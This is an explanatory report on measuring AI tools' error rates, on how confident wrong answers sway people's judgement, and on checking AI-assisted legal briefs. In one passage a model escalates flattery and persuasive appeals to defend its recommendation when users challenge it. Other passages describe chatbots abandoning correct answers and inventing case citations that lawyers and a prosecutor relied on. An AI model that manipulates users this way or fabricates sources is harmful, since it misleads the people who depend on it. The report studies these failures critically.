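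Questions the tool declines to answer reduce the sample. If it answers only 10 of 60 questions and gets all 10 right, its error rate when it does answer could still be as high as 26%. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future work. Three hundred questions about the same rule mostly test whether the tool gets that rule right. If the person checking the answers misses errors, the calculated upper limit on the error rate will be too low.

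### When the model or the task changes

A new version of a tool can be better overall but worse at the task a firm needs it for. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the Artificial Analysis overall index. But Artificial Analysis found that it scored 14 points lower on questions about software code, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. For someone who relies on summaries, such omissions could matter more than the overall improvement.

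Changing the settings can have a similar effect. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11% at high effort (a setting that makes the model reason more before it answers) and 4% at medium effort. A vendor can change the model or its settings without renaming the product, so a firm should ask for notice of such changes and record which version it tested.

The most informative retest runs the old and new versions on the same cases and compares the results case by case. Two versions can each make six errors in 300 cases without sharing any. If that happens, staff who have learned where the old version tends to fail will look for errors in the wrong places. Some new cases are also useful, because an administrator who spends months adjusting the tool's instructions until it passes the original 300 will have a tool that performs better on those cases than on new ones.

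The task can also change while the model stays the same. Good results on questions about retirement dates are weak evidence of how well a tool will handle pensions after a divorce, where the rules are different and the files are much longer. When the scheme changes its rules, the administrator has to correct the answers in its test set, or it will count answers that follow the new rules as errors.

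### Comparison with human error

People make mistakes too, so there is a good case for comparing a tool with them instead of with perfection. If experienced staff get 6% of pension letters wrong and the tool gets 3% wrong, rejecting the tool for its errors would leave members with more wrong letters. Experts can also get many hard questions wrong. Artificial Analysis gives the accuracy of people with PhDs as 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult questions.

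In a fair comparison, staff and the tool handle the same cases, staff work as they normally would, and the marker doesn't know whether staff or the tool wrote each letter. The administrator would also need about 750 letters from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 3% and 6% at the usual level of statistical significance.

Epoch AI, a research group, has compared models with the standard it expects of its employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described tests on the group's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points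 below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to use a tool to grade its own test answers.

These scores are not error rates, because a model can lose marks for an unoriginal research plan that contains no false statements. The standard also reflects what an employer expects, and employees sometimes fall short of it. The study gives a good idea of whether a model could take over Epoch's work, but a firm would have to count the factual mistakes made by both its own staff and a tool to know which makes fewer.

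Even a well-measured human error rate doesn't show how easy the errors are to find. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of an AI company, calls language models "plausibility engines" and is not much reassured by a fall in hallucinations if the remaining ones are hidden. A tool that makes fewer errors than a person can still leave more in the finished work if reviewers catch a smaller share of them.

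In many offices, the choice is also between a person working alone and a person working with the tool. Axios describes a Yale study in which medical students who revised their notes with AI drafts generally maintained the notes' quality, even though the drafts often omitted important details. Testing the drafts alone would have made the tool look worse, and busier or less careful users might have produced worse notes.

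The number of errors also depends on how much work the tool does. Staff who write 50 letters a day and get 6% wrong send out three wrong letters, while a tool that writes 200 and gets 3% wrong sends out six. Ten clerks will usually misunderstand different rules, and one of them may notice another's mistake. If the tool gets a rule wrong, it can make the same mistake in every letter that depends on that rule, and it may repeat the mistake when asked to check.

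## How a confident wrong answer affects judgement

A wrong answer does little harm if the reader rejects it, so a tool's error rate is only part of what a firm needs to know. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later among doctors using software that advises them, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The review raises the concern that a language model's fluent, assured wording makes the bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. Experiments have measured how often people accept a model's wrong answers and how confident they feel afterwards.

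### Puzzles with a secretly unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles in which the intuitive answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Across three experiments, 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at the puzzles. The researchers registered their predictions in advance.

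Participants could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o) built into the survey and were free to ignore its answers. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. Every answer came with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Another 238 people with access to it got 71.0% right when its answer was right, 25 points above the first group, and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, 14 points below (the abstract gives 15). The second group's scores include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chat. When people did consult it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

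Confidence averaged 77% among people with the chatbot and 65% among those without. It was not significantly lower among people who had faced more wrong answers. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after every puzzle and were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

The 79.8% probably overstates the chatbot's influence. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people are tempted to give, so some of those who appeared to follow it would have written the same thing anyway. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the damage.

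In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. The table gives the share of puzzles answered correctly. Its last two columns cover people who consulted the chatbot at least twice.

| Condition | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
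|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

Time pressure lowered accuracy everywhere, but there was no reliable evidence that it made people worse at choosing which answers to follow. People who were rushed but had a correct chatbot did much better than people with unlimited time and no chatbot, which helps explain why busy professionals use these tools.

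Payment and feedback made people more selective. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the comparison group, and followed slightly more of the right ones. Even so, regular users given a wrong answer did far worse than people without the chatbot. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it cannot separate their effects. Few offices could provide similar feedback, because a lawyer or an accountant may learn of a mistake months later or never. Axios mentions a March 2026 paper in which the main reason service workers did not check AI output was that nobody was paying attention to the errors.

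Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who did better on a reasoning test were less likely to. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a similar result from an image-sorting task in which the guidance was right only half the time. People who liked AI did worse than those who did not, but only among participants who believed the guidance came from AI rather than from humans.

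Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a model's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time, corrected it 19.7% of the time, and replaced it with another wrong answer 7.1% of the time. The experiments recorded people's answers but not their reasoning, so someone who studied the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, just like someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw called the work "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map".

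### Fewer admissions of ignorance

The puzzles did not measure whether people would admit that they did not know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Few texts mention such details, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. (Some leading models often got most of them right, so the study gives no estimate of how often AI is wrong.)

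In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult an AI model declined 3%. Among the groups not paid for accuracy, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. Average confidence, which only one experiment measured, rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* presents these figures together, although they come from different sets of participants.

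Another of the experiments, with 843 people, allows a full comparison. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. They received a reminder before each question.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28 | 40 | 32 |
| AI available, no payment | 11 | 87 | 2 |
| No AI, payment | 27 | 32 | 41 |
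| AI available, payment | 16 | 76 | 8 |

Without payment, access to the model more than doubled the number of wrong answers. The number of right answers also fell, so some people must have given up an answer they would have got right. Payment led people to consult the model less often and get more answers right, but it undid only a small part of the damage.

In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared on screen without participants asking for it. Unpaid participants declined to answer 1% of questions, compared with 35% without AI. Many search engines and office programs now display AI suggestions this way.

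Sensible delegation could still explain these results, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot because the model was nearly always wrong. Whether it is sensible to trust an adviser depends on what one knows about it, and nobody told the participants that the model was bad at these questions. Unpaid participants lost nothing by guessing, and paid participants could reasonably have expected the model to be right more often than wrong, which was enough to make answering worthwhile. The results are still a warning to professionals, who often know no more than these participants did about where a tool fails. No one has yet tested whether people say "I don't know" as rarely when the model is usually right.

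### Long explanations and persuasive replies

Readers tend to trust longer answers more. Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers with an explanation of around 100 words, one of around 30 words, or only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then worked out what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that a doubtful answer began with "I am not sure". Readers' ratings became more accurate, but their own answers to the questions did not. A professional who can look up a doubtful point might benefit more from such wording.

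Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people use AI answers. They found that explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources and visible inconsistencies tend to reduce reliance on wrong ones. They reason that a source makes an answer easier to check, but an explanation may only make it feel complete.

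Asking the model to justify its answer produces still more explanation. In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Walsh describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. In many of the 4,339 prompts the researchers logged, the employees asked for clarification or challenged the model's suggestions.

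The first replies to these challenges added statistics and comparisons that supported the original recommendation. When a consultant pushed further, the replies contained apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the recommendation stayed the same. Further questions brought a wider mix of logical argument, claims to credibility and friendly "we" language. The researchers call this escalation "persuasion bombing".

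Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If there was no correct answer, the original choice that the replies defended was not necessarily an error. Counting persuasive replies also doesn't measure how many consultants accepted a worse recommendation because of them. The study is better evidence of how one old model replied than of how much harm the replies did.

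Chatbots can also back down too easily. Axios describes the familiar reply in which the model agrees that it was wrong and then makes another mistake. A user who challenges a correct figure may therefore get an apology and a wrong figure. Because models can also defend their errors, a model's reaction to a challenge is poor evidence of whether its answer was right. The user has to check the answer outside the chat.

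People may abandon a judgement they have already made when a machine gives a different answer, even without a persuasive argument. Scientific American describes a simulation in which participants classified people in images as civilians or enemy combatants and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. The participants' first judgements were mostly accurate, but they reversed them in most cases where the robot disagreed.

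### Professionals given wrong advice

Most of these participants had little expertise in the questions they faced. Doctors diagnosing patients know much more about their task, but they also make mistakes when AI advice is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and ordinary medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

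Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the other cases were unaffected, the loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points. The effect might have been larger if everyone had consulted ChatGPT, since only about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

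The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that compared AI advice with a baseline. Correct advice made accurate decisions far more likely, while incorrect advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline. The paper also notes that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

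Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a confident wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale after being shown suggested ratings. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

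| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference. A manager who looked only at those cases would have had no reason to think that the senior radiologists used the system more safely. The suggestions were ratings, without a chatbot's fluent prose, so persuasive wording cannot explain the result.

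Wrong advice was much more common in both experiments than it would be with a good tool. Rarer errors could do less damage in total, but each may be harder to catch, because a reviewer who has seen hundreds of right answers has less reason to look closely at the next one.

Inexperienced staff can also gain the most from a tool when it is right. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare disease that inflames the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that much of the benefit disappeared when the suggestions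 were biased.

The nearest evidence on analysts comes from a 2023 experiment with 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants. According to *The source list*, an annotated bibliography of AI research, consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its ability were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. Comparable trials with lawyers and officials are hard to find. Courts have caught many lawyers citing invented cases, some more than once, but court records contain only the errors that lawyers missed. Nobody can calculate a detection rate without also counting the errors that lawyers noticed and removed.

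### Warnings and more specific cues

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one study, a "ChatGPT can make mistakes" notice did not change how far medical students followed the chatbot's diagnostic advice.

Scientific American reports that researchers at Boston University warned some students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths, then set students tasks of both kinds. Students who were warned were significantly more likely to check the summaries. The warning had no significant effect on whether they checked the maths, and few students did.

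Some students said they already trusted AI to do maths, and some said that the time limit, which imitated a workplace deadline, had made them check less. Chi B. Vu, a co-author, concluded that competing pressures had overridden the message. The students' trust may have been partly reasonable, since some models are now very good at maths. Users can easily dismiss a warning about a weakness they no longer encounter, and it could make them take the next warning less seriously.

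Longer lessons have also had disappointing results. Puppart and Aru gave some high school students a text on how ChatGPT works and where it fails (*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, 2025). The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong ones, and the text did not reduce this.

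People can also become more sceptical of AI in general and still be influenced by a particular false claim. In two experiments with 1,223 people, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found that an advance warning lowered trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article. Correcting the article's claims did reduce its influence, but only the warning and the correction together removed it entirely.

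A general warning applies to every answer, so it gives the reader no reason to check one rather than another. Warnings about specific weaknesses seem to work better. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which descriptions of where a system tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested giving physicians a cue with each AI recommendation. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six fictitious patients, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence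 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The wide interval means the benefit could be small. The researchers also planted the errors themselves, and other models may detect a planted error more easily than one they would have made too. If all four models had learned the same outdated dose, the light could be green even though the answer was wrong.

### When deferring makes sense

Most people rely on advisers who are usually right and accept that they will sometimes be misled. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy, and their results support this more than the phrase "cognitive surrender" suggests. In their first experiment, the chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, compared with 45.8% for people without it. This advantage disappeared among people who received payment and feedback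 in the third experiment. Steyvers and colleagues found that when participants changed a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

Deferring too little to a model can also lead to mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used leading models to identify medical conditions. They did worse than the models alone, and no better than people using their ordinary resources.

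Whether deference helps depends on how accurate the person and the tool are, and on how well the person spots the tool's errors. If a is the tool's accuracy, s the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the person replaces with wrong ones, then

share of final answers that are right = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × s

Suppose an adviser answers 1,000 questions a year, of which 900 are routine and 100 unusual. Working alone, she gets 85% of the routine questions and 75% of the unusual ones right. An AI tool gets 95% of the routine questions and 55% of the unusual ones right. She could use it in several ways.

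| How the adviser works | Routine questions right | Unusual questions right | Wrong answers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 85% | 75% | 160 |
| Accepts every answer | 95% | 55% | 90 |
| Judges answers by reading them (s = 20%, f = 7%) | 89% | 60% | 136 |
| Looks up each answer (s = 80%, f = 1%) | 98% | 90% | 27 |
| Accepts routine answers, does unusual questions alone | 95% | 75% | 70 |

Accepting everything nearly halves her total errors, but her errors on unusual questions rise from 25 to 45. If each error on an unusual question does ten times as much harm as a routine error, total harm rises by more than a quarter.

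Judging answers by reading them gives a worse overall result than accepting them all. On the routine questions, the adviser corrects 9 of the tool's errors but rejects about 60 of its right answers. When a tool is right 95% of the time, overruling it improves the result only if she is more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. Her rejection rates of 20% for wrong answers and 7% for right ones are close to those in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, where participants were less than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one.

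The tool is worse than she is on unusual questions, so it helps only if she catches enough of its errors. If she wrongly changes 1% of its right answers, she has to correct about 46% of its wrong ones to match her accuracy without it. She could easily correct that many by looking up each answer, but that could take as long as working alone.

Dividing the work between them is a good compromise if she can tell which questions are unusual. That may be hard when a rule has changed or a client has left out a detail, because the question still looks routine. Months of correct routine answers could also make her less likely to check. The radiologists, similarly, saw ten correct suggestions before the errors began.

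## Checking AI-assisted legal work

People who judge a model's answer by reading it miss many of its errors. Lawyers can do better by opening the published decisions that most claims in a legal brief cite, but courts keep finding briefs whose writers did not check them.

### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on false material from a model. An opponent's accusation is not enough for a case to be listed, although he includes a few decisions that did not confirm that AI was used.

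The list had 1,455 decisions in mid-May 2026 and 2,334 by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). About 940 of these date from before 2026. In spring, Charlotin told Scientific American that the number of decisions had seemed to be growing exponentially but had levelled off at 350 to 400 a quarter. His latest figures for 2026 fall from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth.

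Part of this fall may disappear as more decisions from the later months are found. The first-quarter figure is already well above the plateau Charlotin described in spring, probably because he has since found more decisions from that quarter. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". Another possible explanation is that misdescribed real cases, which judges are less likely to notice, are replacing invented ones.

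Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), a guide from the non-profit Free Law Project. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Star, 2026) reports that filers mostly used mainstream chatbots, above all ChatGPT, though that may only reflect how many people use ChatGPT. In Britain, a barrister's separate tracker reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

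None of these counts gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write, though the number is probably large. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* describes Stanford research that found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, in two Californian counties. If courts worldwide received a million AI-assisted filings a year, 1,500 decisions would be 0.15% of them, or 0.015% if they received ten million.

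The number of errors is uncertain too. An error gets onto the list only if an opponent or a judge notices it, the judge mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. If the parties settle first, there may be no decision. His coverage is also better for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight versions of ChatGPT, each the default for free users when it was current, and checked more than 8,000 citations in the results. They counted a citation as wrong if the case did not exist or had a different name. Early versions got about 25% wrong. The best version, from mid-2024, got 1.23% wrong, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, got 6.57% wrong.

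If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one such error at the lower rate and a 74% chance at the higher rate. The newer versions also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so each document took longer to check. All eight versions are now out of date, and paid legal tools may do better.

### Five citation errors

A US citation such as 995 F.2d 348 gives the volume, the series of law reports and the page where the case begins. Lawyers usually add a second page number for the passage they rely on. Liu and colleagues sort the errors they found in court filings into five types, listed in the table from easiest to hardest for a person to check.

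| Error | Check | Share of errors GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Look up the citation in a legal database | Over 80% |
| The name belongs to another case | Compare the name, court and date with the case that comes up | Over 80% |
| The page number is wrong | Turn to the page | 52.8% |
| The quotation is false | Search the decision for the exact words | 95.2% |
| The case does not support the point | Read the decision | 83.2% |

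The last column comes from a test of automated checking. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were common, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 case summaries written by older models. GPT-5 then checked 390 of these items as an agent, using legal databases and web search. A blog post by the same researchers, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gives success rates of 100% for nonexistent cases and 97.1% for wrong names, but only 18.2% for wrong page numbers.

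**Nonexistent cases.** CourtListener, a free database run by the Free Law Project, has a lookup tool that takes the user to the case behind a citation. Developers can check a whole brief at once against more than 18 million citations. Free databases are incomplete, so a failed lookup does not prove that a case is invented, and a lawyer should try a second database before accusing anyone. One test contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, and GPT-5 flagged 25%.

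Asking the chatbot for the text of a case does not verify that the case is real. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, two New York lawyers submitted what looked like copies of the decisions they had cited, but ChatGPT had written both the citations and the copies.

One of the ChatGPT documents cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348, but the case that begins on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co*. People also made citation errors before AI. One of the older briefs cited *Vela v. City of Houston* in volume 216 when it is in volume 276. Searching for the case name distinguishes a typing error from an invented case, because a mistyped citation still refers to a real case that can be found.

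**Wrong page numbers** are easy for a lawyer with a subscription to catch but hard for software without one, because official page numbers often come from commercial publishers. About a fifth of the decisions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. A wrong page number may be a harmless slip, or it may mean that nobody opened the case.

**False quotations.** Software is good at catching false quotations when it has the full text of the source, because it only has to check whether the words match. In one planted error, a dispute that "falls within those carve-outs" became one that "resides within those exclusions". The meaning is almost the same, so even a lawyer who knows the case could easily miss the change. Searching for a short, distinctive phrase is quicker than searching for the whole quotation, which may not match if it contains legitimate cuts. The checker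 should also confirm whose words are being quoted, since a decision can quote a losing argument at length.

When a cited case is real but may not support the point, the checker has to read enough of the decision to know what the court decided and why. An Alabama brief falsely quoted the court in *Auto-Owners Insurance Co. v. Abston* as saying that a jury should decide when a victim discovered a fraud. The court had held that the claim was too late as a matter of law and should never have gone to a jury, so the case helped the other side. GPT-5 found most planted errors of this type, while weaker models found only about half.

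A citation can pass all five checks and still be useless if a later court has overruled the case. Lawyers check this with a citator, a service that records how later decisions have treated each case. Commercial citators require a subscription, and the Free Law Project is still building a free one.

### How far to trust an automated checker

A buyer needs to know both what share of errors a system finds and how often the passages it flags are wrong. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the planted errors overall, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, raised far fewer false alarms but missed more errors.

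| Per 100 planted errors | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84 | 16 | about 122 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63 | 37 | about 20 |

About a quarter of all citations in the full set contained an error. In a carefully prepared brief the proportion should be much lower, so a larger share of the flags would be false. The excerpts were short, with a median of two citations. GPT-5 had 30 steps per excerpt, and more than a third of its misses happened because it ran out of steps. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations.

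These models are no longer the best available, and current ones may do better. A checker that misses one error in six can help find mistakes, but relying on it to clear a document is unsafe. A lawyer may wrongly treat every unflagged citation as checked.

Suppose a brief has 30 citations. At a minute each, looking them up would take about half an hour, while reading the cases properly might take 15 minutes each, or seven and a half hours in total. A lawyer could reasonably let software look up the citations and compare quotations word for word, then spend her own time reading. If she is short of time, she should start with the cases essential to her argument. But she can't sign the brief unless someone has read the rest, so it may be better to cite fewer cases.

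### Testing the legal research tools

Lawyers can also use products that search a legal database before answering. In 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive said this reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in Westlaw's AI tool. Magesh and colleagues tested that tool, along with Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI.

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so they could not pick the questions that made the tools look worst. The set had 80 general research questions, 70 about particular places or recent changes in the law, 22 that contained a false assumption and 30 about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. People with legal training scored every answer by hand. Another scorer, who had not seen the first scores, marked 48 of the answers and agreed on 85.4% of them.

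| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | more than 1 in 6 |

An answer counted as incomplete if it was a refusal, was irrelevant, or was correct but gave no source. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but mostly because it gave few complete answers. Nearly half of its complete answers were wrong or wrongly sourced. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they were more likely to contain at least one error. Measuring errors per sentence would have narrowed the gap between those two tools.

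All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working without a database. The remaining errors often misrepresented how courts work. One answer from Westlaw's tool described the Nebraska Supreme Court reversing the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which a state court cannot do. Another presented a company's announcement about its own policy as a court ruling.

Trick questions did not inflate the error rates, since accuracy was highest on the questions with false assumptions and lower on the ones that resemble ordinary legal work. The test's age is a more serious limitation. Magesh and colleagues ran it between March and May 2024, and Westlaw's tool appeared to use GPT-4, so the 17% and 33% figures are not a reliable estimate of how often a tool sold in late 2026 is wrong. They are still good evidence against accepting a vendor's accuracy claims without checking them.

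Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, ran a newer test on whole briefs. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside, conceded points their client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A citation check won't catch a needless concession, so finding one takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

Magesh and colleagues compared the tools with GPT-4, not with lawyers, so their study can't settle whether a tool makes more mistakes than the person it assists. Liu and colleagues provide a little evidence about lawyers' own mistakes. Their automated checker found more than ten genuine citation errors in the briefs from before 2022, which lawyers had written for federal appeal courts. The examples they give are slips, such as a wrong volume number or "over" in place of "of" in a quotation, and the cited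 cases were real and could still be found.

### An apology with two more invented cases

In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court dismissed an appeal over a family trust because of the lawyer's citations (McCool, 2026, *Laurie Ibach and Mark Stewart v. Bruce Stewart*). The lawyer's opening brief contained invented cases and false quotations, and his opponent's brief listed them over several pages.

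The lawyer replied in a footnote. He admitted misquoting two law journal articles, blamed his first use of an AI research tool and promised that the mistake would not happen again. In the next sentence he cited two cases that do not exist. His opponent had already told the court that one of them could not be found.

Brauner reports in *Alabama Supreme Court drops the gavel on lawyer who apparently used AI* that one justice found this hard to imagine unless the lawyer had used AI to write the apology. The judges had to trace the reply brief's other citations themselves. A case cited on trustees who enrich themselves was about school funding.

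The lawyer's clients lost their appeal. The court ordered him to pay $17,200 of the other side's legal fees and twice the appeal's costs, and barred him from filing there without another lawyer's signature (Maynard Nexsen, *Alabama Supreme Court Appellate Alert*, 2026).

The warning gave case names and page numbers, but he still did not check the list. He treated the errors as two bad quotations, when they came from a way of working that affected the whole brief. Once one citation is found to be invented, every other citation from the same process needs to be checked from scratch, including those in the correction.

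### A correction that removed only the quotation marks

The Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* involved better safeguards and subtler errors. In January 2026 the defendants pointed out invented quotations and legal claims in the plaintiffs' brief. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version, in which he had deleted the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases (Will, 2026, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*).

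The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that people who manage a company for others usually share its financial interests. *Perconti* concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and does not contain that idea. The correction made the error harder to find because it removed the quotation marks. A simple text search would have shown that the quotation was not in the case, but a checker would have to read the case to discover that it doesn't support the paraphrase.

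Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who gave the citation check for an AI-assisted brief to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed it without verifying the cases himself. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool he used. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had taken its AI ethics training. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 but did not penalize the firm, citing its safeguards.

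### An invented precedent in a prosecutor's file

In the English case, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided in April 2026 to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. Her internal record of the decision referred three times to a 2024 case, *R v J*, that does not exist.

Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports that a chief prosecutor confirmed the prosecutor's decision six days later. The boy's lawyers found the nonexistent case only after the CPS disclosed the prosecutor's record in October, more than five months after she wrote it. The prosecutor said she had meant a real House of Lords decision from 2009.

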